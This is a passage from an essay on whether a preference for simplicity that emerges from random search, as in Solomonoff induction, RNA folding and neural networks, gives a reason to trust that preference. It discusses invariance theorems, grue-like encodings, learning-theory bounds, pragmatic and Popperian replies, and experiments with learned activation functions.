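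Knowledge of what is likely to work also guides researchers' choices but not mutations, so the researchers' search is at best partly blind. The automated search by Teney and colleagues, which found a function much like GELU, comes closer to a controlled test.

Selection can also introduce a bias that nobody was looking for. Residual connections and layer normalisation, for example, may have spread because they stabilise training, and their bias towards simplicity may have spread as a result. Selection for speed may have similar side effects, since a design that runs slowly on existing chips gets fewer trials and is less likely to become popular.

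All these searches depend on some regularity in the world. Genes that helped parents will help their children only if conditions stay similar, and an architecture that did well on old datasets will do well on new ones only if the datasets have something in common. Solomonoff's random programs are also more likely to produce this sort of regularity. A program that applies one law at every step is shorter than one that changes the law at an arbitrary step. Specifying one step among a million takes about 20 bits, so random typing is roughly a million times less likely to produce the program that changes the law.

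### Where past success misleads

A stable world isn't necessarily simple. If every generation of Turney's organisms faced the same patternless list of 32 answers, they would evolve to produce it by instinct, but this would not favor a bias toward simple answers on other problems.

A strong bias can also become a handicap when conditions change. In Turney's model with a 1 per cent error rate, suppose the correct answer to one of the 32 inputs changed. An organism that followed its old instinct on that input 79 per cent of the time would pass the test only about a fifth as often as before, while a pure learner's pass rate would stay the same. Turney accepts this drawback, and his advice to strengthen a bias over time applies only when the problem stays fairly stable.

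Even in a stable environment, selection can favour beliefs that are usually false. Suppose a predator causes one in 50 of the rustles an animal hears. Running away uses one unit of energy, and ignoring a predator does as much harm as losing 100 units. Over 50 rustles, an animal that always runs loses 50 units, and one that never runs loses the equivalent of 100 on average. If these are the only two inherited tendencies, selection favours treating every rustle as a predator, although this is wrong 49 times in 50.

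Hubálek (2025) stresses the Darwinian point in *On Two Underappreciated Motifs of Quine's Naturalism* that organisms cope with their environments without necessarily copying the structure of the world. For example, an animal that sorts berries by colour may eat well and still group together plants that are not closely related. This limits what Quine's explanation can establish about the sense of similarity.

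Selection by researchers has the same limitation. An architecture that researchers kept because it worked on photographs has a bias that suits photographs. Other problems may need a different bias, as Teney and colleagues found with rapidly alternating arithmetic patterns.

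## Whether the bias is hidden in the choice of encoding

A sceptic can accept that guess-and-check favours simple hypotheses but deny that random search creates this preference. The sceptic argues that neither a uniform draw nor a test of fit adds a preference, so it must already be in the encoding. Whoever chose the encoding would then have determined the bias, and random search would only reveal it.

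### A computer that flips the last bit

A small change to the nine-bit computer makes the sceptic's point. If the first bit of a code is 0, the computer now prints the next two bits four times and flips the last bit of the result. If the first bit is 1, it prints the remaining eight bits unchanged, as before. The codes that begin with 001 used to print 01010101 and now print 01010100. After the bits 010101, the same four strings fit, but their codes have moved:

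| String | Codes on the original computer | Codes on the altered computer |
|---|---|---|
| 01010101 | 65 | 1 |
| 01010100 | 1 | 65 |
| 01010110 | 1 | 1 |
| 01010111 | 1 | 1 |

The learner still draws codes uniformly and still needs 7.5 guesses on average, but it now predicts 01010100 with probability 65/68, or about 96 per cent. The first learner predicted the opposite last bit with the same probability.

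The data give no reason to choose one computer over the other. On both, 68 of the 512 codes print a string that begins with 010101, so those first six bits are equally probable. A computer could give 65 codes to any four of the 256 strings and one code to each of the rest. That allows about 175 million different computers, and only one of them favours the four strings that repeat a pair.

Goodman's puzzle about green and grue emeralds has the same structure, because both words fit every emerald examined so far. Which word has the simpler definition depends on which words a language treats as basic. In English, green seems simpler because the definition of grue switches from green to blue at a certain date. But suppose a language has the basic words "grue" and "bleen", with bleen things being blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Its speakers would have to mention the date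 to define green, as grue before it and bleen afterwards.

The two computers are related in the same way. If people wrote every eight-bit string with its last digit inverted, the altered computer would simply repeat a pair, and the original would repeat a pair and then change a digit. Neth (2022) makes the point with programming languages in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. In Python, a program that prints 0s forever takes two lines, and his program for ten 0s followed by endless 1s takes six. In a language with a built-in command for the second sequence, its program would be the shorter one. Neth calls a machine of this kind "gruesome".

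### How far universal machines agree

A defender of simplicity can reply that the nine-bit computer is too limited to be a fair example, and that universal machines cannot differ so freely. Under Solomonoff's definition, set out in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025), a machine is universal if it can imitate any other machine after reading a fixed string. If this string is 100 bits long, any program for the other machine runs on the universal one with those 100 bits added at the front, so the shortest program for an output is at most 100 bits longer on the universal machine than on the other. If both machines are universal, the same holds in the opposite direction, perhaps with a different constant. This is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found independently in the 1960s.

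The theorem also limits how much a bad choice of machine can harm predictions. If a program of *l* bits prints a sequence, random typing gives the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−*l*). Whenever the learner gives the correct next digit a probability of one half or less, the probability of everything seen so far falls by at least half. That probability can never fall below 2^(−*l*), so the learner can make at most *l* such mistakes, however long the sequence continues. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes, changing the universal machine changes the number of errors only by a constant.

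That constant can be larger than any amount of data the learner will ever see. For example, suppose a machine checks whether the first thousand bits of its input are all 1s. If they are, it runs the rest as a program on an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise, it prints the rest unchanged. This machine is universal because it can run any program that follows a thousand 1s. Suppose the ordinary machine gives an endless row of 0s a probability of 1/1,024. After seeing a thousand 0s, a learner that uses the new machine still gives the next 0 a probability of only about 50 per cent. After 1,020 0s, that probability is about 99.95 per cent. For the first thousand 0s, the learner behaves almost exactly like the one with the flat prior. If the thousand were replaced with a trillion, it would do so for about a trillion 0s.

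Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that the theorem depends on whether the machines or the sequence are chosen first. If we fix two machines and then examine longer and longer sequences, the difference between their complexities becomes negligible per digit. If we fix the sequence first, we can then choose two machines whose complexities for it differ by any amount. A scientist with finite data is in the second situation. Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend universal induction, also accept that a universal prior can spread its probability in any way over sequences of a given finite length.

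*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* replies that the constant is of reasonable size for reasonable universal machines. This may well be true of the machines people use, but it does not explain why the others are unreasonable. A small constant also protects less than it seems to, because it limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not when it makes them. Suppose a machine prints a million 0s followed by endless 1s if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise runs the remaining bits on the ordinary machine. Every ordinary program gets only one bit longer. But after a million 0s, a learner using this machine predicts a 1, with odds of about a thousand to one. If another 0 appears, its predictions match the ordinary learner's from then on.

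Mistakes can matter more for a system that acts on its predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's method to choose its actions. No invariance theorem is known for AIXI, and they found that a bad choice of universal machine can make it misbehave drastically. A predictor sees the next digit even when its prediction was wrong, but an agent that wrongly expects disaster from an action may never try it and so never discover the mistake.

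Many defenders rely instead on long-run convergence. Neth explains that any two Solomonoff priors almost surely come to agree as data accumulate, because neither rules out anything that the other allows. But no computer can calculate these priors, so a real learner can use only an approximation, and approximations need not converge. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable learner has a computable sequence it never learns to predict. We can construct this sequence by writing, at each step, the digit to which the learner assigns the lower probability. The flat learner assigns both digits the same probability, so we can write 0 every time. It will always give the next 0 a probability of one half, so more data will never bring it into agreement with a learner that expected endless 0s from the start. Neth concludes that defenders can appeal to convergence or to computable approximations,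 but not to both.

### What Solomonoff's method assumes

Solomonoff's method gives more probability to sequences with shorter programs, and Solomonoff proved that its predictions converge to the correct probabilities for every source in a very wide class. Together, these facts can still look like evidence that a preference for simplicity makes predictors reliable. Sterkenburg (2016) examines this argument in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*.

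His analysis starts from a second way to build the same predictors. We list all the effective hypotheses, meaning those whose probabilities a computer can approximate ever more closely from below. We use an effective rule to give each one a starting weight above zero, then average their predictions, updating the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved in 2013 that this method yields exactly the same set of predictors as feeding random bits into universal machines. The second method does not rely on short programs, and its weights can favour whichever hypotheses we like, including gruesome ones, as long as no effective hypothesis gets zero.

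The proof of reliability doesn't depend on simplicity either. If the true hypothesis has weight *w*, the expected extra loss from not knowing it, summed over all predictions, is at most −log₂ *w* bits. This limit is 1 bit for a weight of 1/2 and 10 bits for a weight of 1/1,024. It holds for any countable set of hypotheses that contains the true one. As Sterkenburg points out, the argument for Occam's razor therefore reduces to the claim that predictors which assume an effective source are reliable if the source is effective.

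His 2026 chapter adds that the random bits need not come from a fair coin. Suppose the monkey at the typewriter hits 1 nine times in ten. It then types twenty 1s in a row with probability 0.12 but types 00 with probability only 0.01, so it can be more likely to type a 20-bit program than a two-bit one. Across all suitable universal machines, this monkey still produces the same set of predictors as one that hits 0 and 1 equally often. If the same predictors can arise with or without a preference for short codes, that preference cannot be what makes them reliable.

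Sterkenburg's argument seems right as a criticism of the attempted proof, but it does not show that the preference disappears on any particular machine. A learner that runs random programs on an ordinary computer still favours an endless row of 0s over a million 0s followed by 1s. Universal machines share an assumption about which patterns a computer can find, and each adds its own ranking of those patterns.

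Sterkenburg has become more sceptical. In 2016 he thought it more natural to treat effectiveness as a limit on our methods than as a fact about the world, and suggested that Solomonoff's predictor might be the best that any effective method could achieve. The 2026 chapter shows that this suggestion fails because the predictor is not effective, even though the probabilities used to build it are.

A weak preference for simpler hypotheses remains whichever machine is chosen. A contributor to the forum thread *New Philosophical Work on Solomonoff Induction* points out that probabilities must sum to one, so with infinitely many hypotheses most of the complex ones must be improbable. For example, at most a thousand hypotheses can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, so if each level of complexity contains finitely many hypotheses, every hypothesis beyond some level must fall below that figure.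 But the contributor adds that this holds only in the limit, and a particular complex hypothesis can still be very probable.

### When any preference counts as simplicity

The sceptic can go further and argue that every bias is a preference for simplicity if we choose the code to suit it. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any set of probabilities has a matching code that gives more probable outputs shorter descriptions, as the labels behind the general upper bound do. On the altered computer, 01010100 has probability 65/512 and gets a three-bit code, while 01010101 has probability 1/512 and gets a nine-bit one. By this measure, the altered learner prefers simple strings just as much as the original. A learner that gave half its probability to the patternless string 01101110 would also count as preferring simplicity, since that string would have a one-bit code.

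The claim that an encoding favours simple outputs is therefore meaningful only if simplicity is measured independently of the outputs' probabilities. The experiments on RNA, the biological clock and random neural networks used Lempel–Ziv compression, which was not built from the probabilities in any of these systems. They could have found no relation between complexity and probability, as happened with the random tables of 1s and −1s that Dingle and colleagues tried.

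Sterkenburg finds it interesting that the random networks in the experiments by Mingard and colleagues follow a popular compression algorithm so closely, but he objects to treating this as an approximation to a single universal preference for simplicity. He would rather ask which kinds of data this particular bias suits. That seems the right way to describe the finding. The networks have a definite and measurable bias, whether or not "simplicity" is the best name for it.

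Researchers also choose how to encode the outputs. In the biological clock model, suppose they had inverted the digits at 25 randomly chosen positions out of 50, using the same positions in every string. The curves and their probabilities would be the same, but a steadily rising curve, normally recorded as a row of 1s, would become a string that the compressor could barely shorten. The usual encoding is much more natural, but the compressor's results cannot establish that, because they depend only on the strings.

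### Encodings that nobody designed

The sceptic is right that the bias lies in the encoding, which follows from the mathematics of guess-and-check. The sceptic also claims that someone put it there, which is false of RNA. Nobody chose the chemistry by which RNA folds, yet the folds that random sequences produce most often usually compress well. Engineers chose the ReLU function and the layered structure of neural networks, but there is little sign that they did so to make random weights compute simple functions.

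If all encodings were equally likely, it would be a strange coincidence for unrelated ones to share a bias. Defenders can explain the shared bias with the reasoning behind the general upper bound on output probability. That reasoning implies that an encoding needs a long description to make a particular complex output common, and physical laws and network architectures have fairly short descriptions.

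This argument rules out encodings that favour arbitrary strings much more effectively than it rules out grue-like ones. To favour four arbitrary strings on the nine-bit computer, a designer has to specify which four, and picking one set from 175 million takes about 27 bits. But flipping the last bit takes only one short extra instruction. The machine that switches to 1s after a million 0s needs about 20 bits for the number and a few more for the rule.

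The argument also does not show that a short encoding must favour simple outputs. Replacing ReLU with a sine function, for example, barely changes a network's description but makes random networks compute far more complex functions.

### Whether the argument is circular

The length of an encoding also depends on the language used to measure it. In the notation that inverts the last digit, the original computer is the one with the extra instruction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* considers requiring a universal machine to be easy to simulate on some reference machine, and finds that this only moves the choice to the reference machine.

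Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to do without a reference machine. He reasoned that unnatural computers should be hard for others to emulate, so he studied a process in which universal computers emulate one another at random. If the process settled into stable proportions, the share of time spent at each computer would measure how natural it is without favouring any computer in advance. He proved that no such stable proportions exist for the set of all computers. Restricting the set can remove some of the dependence on the machine, but then someone has to choose the restriction. Müller also suggests that every other attempt must fail in principle, which goes further than his proof.

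Even with an agreed language, we would still need a reason to expect short encodings. Suppose we draw one of the 175 million variants of the nine-bit computer uniformly, and then a random code for it. Every string is equally likely to be among the four favourites, so after the bits 010101 each of the four remaining strings again has a probability of 1/4, and the bias disappears. To restore it, we would have to draw shorter descriptions more often, which is the preference we were trying to explain. The argument is circular as a justification for preferring simplicity.

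Ebtekar and colleagues respond by giving up the search for an absolute measure. They replace simplicity with accessibility, which is how short a string can identify something from a given "information vantage point", meaning everything the learner already has access to. The whole text of *Hamlet* is long, but "Text of Hamlet" is enough for a reader who has memorised the play. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another predictor can do substantially better than Solomonoff's method from this vantage point only if its code contains information about the data that the vantage point lacks. Nobody can invent such a predictor by ingenuity alone, because small programs cannot create that information.

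This is a good answer to which machine a learner should use, since a learner has to start with the machine it has. However, it does not distinguish green from grue. If a learner had only the altered computer, 01010100 would be the accessible continuation, and under the theory the learner should predict it. Ebtekar and colleagues claim only that no realistic alternative would do much better, not that the method is sure to predict accurately. Their bound also has a hidden constant that depends on the underlying computer.

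The appeal to short encodings works better as an explanation of the bias than as a justification for it. If we describe encodings in the ordinary language of chemistry or computing, we can check whether those with short descriptions tend to favour outputs that compress well. Some do not, but if most do, that would explain why RNA and neural networks have similar biases. It would still leave open whether simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

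### What "unwritten" can mean

A bias can be a property of the encoding without being written in the instructions. None of the instructions for the nine-bit computer include a rule preferring 01010101 to 01010100. To discover the preference, someone has to count the codes for each string. The bias is as definite as a written rule, but it is a property of all the codes together.

A bias can be intended even if no rule states it. The altered computer also has no rule about which strings to prefer, but its designer may have added the flip to make learners predict 01010100. To tell whether a bias is unintended, we need to know how the encoding came about. RNA chemistry had no designer, and a network's designer may have chosen its parts to make training faster. The same distribution of codes could arise in any of these ways, and guess-and-check would give the same results each time.

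Written and unwritten biases also differ in how we can remove them. In a learner that follows minimum description length, we can delete the instruction to compare lengths. Guess-and-check has no such instruction, so we would have to replace the encoding, and every replacement has its own distribution of codes. Even printing eight random bits exactly as typed is an encoding, and it produces the flat prior.

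## Whether an emergent preference for simplicity is a reason to trust it

On the nine-bit computer, counting codes fully explains why guess-and-check usually continues the pattern 010101. But the count is not a reason to believe the prediction, because a similar count explains the opposite prediction equally well on the altered computer, which flips the last bit.

An emergent bias can be wrong even though no designer picked it to favour a particular conclusion. To trust it, we need some connection between the bias and the truth, unless we can show that trust doesn't require one.

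### Whether real data are simple

One possible connection is that the world produces simple data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that almost all possible datasets have no pattern. The no-free-lunch theorems average over all possible datasets, and therefore almost entirely over data from which nobody could learn anything.

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether the labels in real datasets differ from random ones by using trained networks to compress them. If a model gives the correct label a probability *q*, recording that label takes about −log₂ *q* bits. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and a model gives each correct label a probability of 0.9. The labels then take about 152 bits instead of 1,000. If the model itself takes 300 bits to describe, the total is about 470 bits, including some overhead. Random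 labels would compress this far at most about once in 10¹⁵⁹ datasets. Goldblum and colleagues found large savings in tables of data and in photographs, and they reject with extremely high confidence the hypothesis that the labels are uniformly random.

They also turned tables of data, such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and used them to train networks designed for photographs. Although the tables had no spatial structure, bounds based on how far the trained networks could be compressed explained most of the networks' accuracy. This suggests that quite different kinds of data share some structure that the networks' bias suits.

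However, all of these measurements concern data we have already collected. Suppose the first 1,000 labels follow a simple rule and the next 1,000 come from tossing a coin. The 2,000 labels together are still highly compressible, but the rule is useless for the second half. To rule out such a case, we have to assume that unseen labels resemble the ones we have seen, which is what an argument for induction was supposed to show. Testing on held-back labels doesn't remove the assumption, because those labels were also collected before we rely on the learner.

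Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge the problem of justifying induction without circularity, but their argument does not solve it. It shows only that if future data resemble past data, the structure shared across problems can explain why one learner succeeds on many of them, and the no-free-lunch theorems are not a practical reason to expect it to fail.

### What learning theory guarantees

*Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) defends simplicity without assuming that the world is simple. It builds on a "core argument" that Sterkenburg published in 2025 and relies on statistical learning theory, which studies when a hypothesis's error on the training examples is a good guide to its error on new cases. This depends on the class of hypotheses from which the learner chooses. If the class is very large, the learner can probably find a hypothesis that fits the training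 examples by luck.

A standard bound that Goldblum and colleagues use shows the effect. Before seeing the data, we give each hypothesis *h* a weight *P*(*h*), with the weights summing to at most one. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of *n* examples, every hypothesis satisfies

error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √([ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2*n*)

With 1,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the last term is about 7 percentage points if the class contains 1,000 hypotheses of equal weight. If the class contains all 2¹⁰²⁴ yes-or-no functions of ten yes-or-no inputs, again with equal weight, the term is about 60 points, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

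For infinite classes, theorists use capacity, which measures how flexibly a class can fit different labels. A threshold that calls every number above it large cannot make 2 large and 8 small, so the class of all such thresholds has low capacity. Capacity is different from the number of adjustable parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the sine curves sin(*αx*), which have only one parameter but infinite capacity. The field's central theorem is that training error is a reliable guide for every hypothesis in a class, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the class has finite capacity. The guarantee is stronger when the capacity is lower.

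Sterkenburg concludes that anyone who wants this guarantee must either keep the class simple or accept a somewhat worse fit to get a hypothesis from a simpler class. This preference for simplicity helps us find out how good our hypothesis is, without assuming that the simple class contains the truth. If we fit a straight line to data that follow a curve, the line will probably have a large training error, and we can then try a richer class.

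This seems to be the best general justification for preferring simplicity, but it depends on the training examples and the new cases being independent draws from the same source. Sterkenburg accepts that this already assumes a kind of uniformity in nature and that the problem of induction remains.

### Why the guarantee does not cover single hypotheses

Random search favours simple individual hypotheses, whereas the theorem concerns the simplicity of a whole class. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that recent explanations of deep learning confuse the two. If a network can fit random labels, the class of functions it can represent is not simple, so researchers say instead that the network favours simple functions among those that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem connecting this kind of simplicity with generalisation, though they don't claim to have checked every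 result. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like an established principle.

The functions in a small class don't have to be simple. If we pick 1,000 patternless functions before seeing any data, the bound gives them the same 7-point guarantee as 1,000 simple functions.

Choosing suitable weights may seem to give us a guarantee for simple hypotheses. Goldblum and colleagues set *P*(*h*) to roughly 2^(−*K*(*h*)), so that simpler hypotheses get more weight. With 1,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, a 20-bit hypothesis that fits perfectly then has an error of at most about 9 per cent on new cases. For a 500-bit hypothesis, the limit is about 42 per cent.

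However, the bound holds for any weights chosen in advance, and using another language could reverse the order of the two lengths, and therefore of the two limits. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a similar reply to more advanced bounds of this kind. These bounds are tight only if the prior gave a high probability to the hypotheses that fit, and that is an assumption about the problem.

The classical guarantee also cannot explain why some learners that fit noisy data perfectly still predict well. Suppose one label in ten is wrong at random. A learner that fits every training example has no training error, but even the best possible hypothesis would disagree with a tenth of new labels. Any valid bound on the gap between training error and error on new labels must therefore be at least 10 percentage points, however much data the learner has.

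Guess-and-check can still have a classical guarantee if it succeeds within a small, preset number of guesses. The learner makes these guesses without looking at the examples, so they form a small class of hypotheses. The guarantee would be the same if every guess were patternless, so a bias towards simplicity helps only if it makes early success more likely.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to fill the gap in the explanations of deep learning. One is to assume that the world is simple, which they doubt as a general claim. They add that this assumption does not yet explain the success of machine learning if that success is our evidence for it. Part of the explanation may instead be how people collect and organise data. For example, images that each show one centred handwritten digit are easier to learn from than photographs of whole pages.

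Batterman and Woodward argue that real images have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Their account makes the assumption about the world more specific and easier to test. But it explains the networks' success only where those regularities occur, and it is not clear that the regularities are a form of simplicity.

### Whether past success is evidence

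The obvious argument for trusting an evolved bias is that it has worked for a very long time, because the creatures that had it survived. David Hume objected that arguments of this kind use induction to justify induction, since we can infer future success from past success only if the future will resemble the past. According to *Is there any Need to Mention Induction?* (Thornton, 2011), Hume described this as "taking that for granted, which is the very point in question".

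A perverse rule can support itself in the same way. Suppose someone always expects patterns to break, and has been wrong a thousand times in a row. Their rule implies that this pattern of failure will also break, so they should expect the rule to work next time. The failures count against the rule only if we already assume that patterns continue.

Selection also cannot distinguish between biases that have always led to the same behaviour. Creatures that expect emeralds to be grue would so far have done as well as creatures that expect them to be green. Someone who already trusts induction can therefore use a record of success to choose between biases that have made different predictions, but the record cannot show that induction itself is reliable.

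Thornton tries to avoid the circularity by making prediction a side effect of storing data efficiently. In his example, a system stores descriptions of five white swans, which are small, medium or large and either flying or swimming. It merges them into one description that allows any of the three sizes and either activity. This description also covers a medium-sized flying swan, which was not among the five, so the system has generalised even though it merged the descriptions only to save space. But Thornton concedes that such predictions succeed only if the world is uniform. We therefore have to assume uniformity to trust the predictions, even though the system can make them without that assumption.

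A pragmatic reply to Hume is that we may have nothing to lose by preferring simplicity. In *Preferring Simplicity*, Gilboa and Samuelson (2009) model this as a game in which "Fate" chooses the process that generates a sequence of 0s and 1s, and "Evolution" chooses a learner's preferences among theories. The learner scores a point for each correct prediction and is judged only by its average score over unlimited time.

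They imagine two commuters, Sally and Lisa, who have recorded whether a bus ran in six successive periods and obtained 010101. Sally picks the simplest theory that fits, so she expects the pattern to continue. Lisa treats all fitting theories alike, so she might pick the binary digits of 43/128, which also begin 010101 but continue 100000.

Suppose Sally always uses the simplest theory that has made no mistakes, and the true theory is the thousandth simplest on her list. She can make at most 999 wrong predictions before she reaches it, which is less than 0.1 per cent of a million predictions. Lisa, who is indifferent to simplicity, may never settle on the true theory and may do no better than chance in the long run. Gilboa and Samuelson prove that a preference for simplicity never does worse than indifference in this game and sometimes does better, except in what they call a simplicity trap,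 where the process is adversarial enough to defeat a learner who prefers simple theories.

This is a good argument for having some order of preference, but not for preferring simplicity in particular. Sally would also reach the true theory eventually if her list put grue before green, or ranked theories by how beautiful they were. Gilboa and Samuelson accept that the order can come from other considerations, and conclude that learning needs some prejudice "whatever its origin or interpretation". The long-run average also ignores any finite number of early mistakes, even though a single one, such as eating a poisonous berry, may kill an animal.

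### Whether guesses need justification

In *Machine Guessing*, Miller rejects the demand for justification altogether. He defends the critical rationalism of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science consists of guesses and attempts to refute them. On this view, observations can only rule out general hypotheses, not produce them or show that they are probably true. For example, if someone guesses that all swans are white and then sees a black one, they can deduce that the guess was wrong. This criticism is what makes science rational, regardless of where the guesses came from.

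Miller applies the same reasoning to rules for producing guesses. A rule such as "try simple hypotheses first" is itself a guess about what will work. On his account, a bias would need no justification, whether it emerged from random search or was written down by a designer. The account fits guess-and-check unusually well, because the learner draws its codes blindly and the data only eliminate them.

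Many hypotheses usually survive criticism, such as the four strings that are consistent with the bits 010101. The encoding's tendency to produce some guesses more often than others then determines what the learner believes after the test.

Gilboa and Samuelson give a similar example from an intelligence test. Most people asked to continue 1, 2, 4, 8 say 16, but a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 7 as the next. They point out that someone who could think of every theory that fits the evidence, but had no way to choose among them, would predict no better than someone who could think of none.

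The objection is stronger for larger problems. Of the 2¹⁰²⁴ yes-or-no functions of ten binary inputs, 2⁹²⁴ still fit after a learner has seen the correct outputs for 100 different input combinations. Thornton similarly objects that eliminating hypotheses is unworkable when there are many of them. In practice, a learner can test only a tiny share of them, and which ones it tests depends on its bias.

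Miller could reply that we can criticise the encoding too. If the altered computer keeps predicting the wrong last bit, its failures refute the claim that it always predicts well. But many other encodings would have made no mistakes so far, and they make different predictions about what comes next, so we still have to choose between them before the next test. Critical rationalism is probably right that we can use a bias without first proving it reliable, but it does not give us a reason to rely on one untested bias over another.

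### Tasks where the usual bias does worse

Experiments can show that a bias is unsuitable for a particular task, even if they cannot prove that it will work in future. Teney and colleagues ran an automated search for activation functions. The search hardly improved on ReLU, which has a strong simplicity bias, for ordinary image classification, but it found much better functions for four other kinds of task.

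The first was tabular data, where ReLU networks were generally less accurate than decision trees across 16 datasets. Learned activation functions closed the gap, and learning a separate function for each input column worked even better, sometimes beating the trees. Teney and colleagues explain that ReLU networks favour smooth functions, while a small change in a table, such as the next day of the week, can change the correct answer abruptly. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and ReLU did fairly well where low complexity was best.

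For regression, they used the same images as for classification but trained each network to output the class as a number, then rounded its answer to the nearest class. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of networks with four hidden layers:

| Images | ReLU | Function learned for that dataset |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| House numbers | 42.9 | 54.1 |
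| CIFAR-10 | 16.1 | 22.6 |

The search tried several settings and kept the best result, so some of the gain might have been luck. Teney and colleagues checked this with a smaller network on Fashion-MNIST. ReLU reached 53.1 per cent, while the learned functions averaged 56.6 per cent across all settings and 57.2 per cent with the best one, so luck explains little of the improvement.

In the third kind of task, each training image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and either part was enough to predict the label. The ReLU network learned to use only the digit. When the digit was no longer informative, its accuracy fell to chance level, 10 per cent. Relying on an easy clue and ignoring a harder one is called shortcut learning. An activation function optimised for the photographs made the network use them more, but with enough training it still relied mainly on the digits.

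The last kind of task was algorithmic, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 27. The learned function made training on this task about ten times faster. Teney and colleagues also searched for one function to suit 22 algorithmic tasks. They scored each function by its speed or accuracy as a share of the best result on each task. The function they found averaged 61.5 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for ReLU.

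The algorithmic results count against ReLU's particular bias more than against simplicity in general. A program that adds two numbers and takes a remainder is very short, so the rule has low Kolmogorov complexity. But its output rises steadily and then drops suddenly to zero, so it is complex by Teney and colleagues' measure, which is how much a function's output varies along a path between inputs. A learner biased toward short programs might find this rule easily. The results are therefore compatible with Goldblum and colleagues' claim that real data have low Kolmogorov complexity, and Teney and colleagues accept that the usual simplicity bias works very well on average.

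The replacements did not always beat ReLU either. In the regression tests, the function learned for CIFAR-10 reached 57.6 per cent on MNIST, about 19 points below ReLU. A function learned on all four datasets together beat ReLU by only 0.4 points on average.
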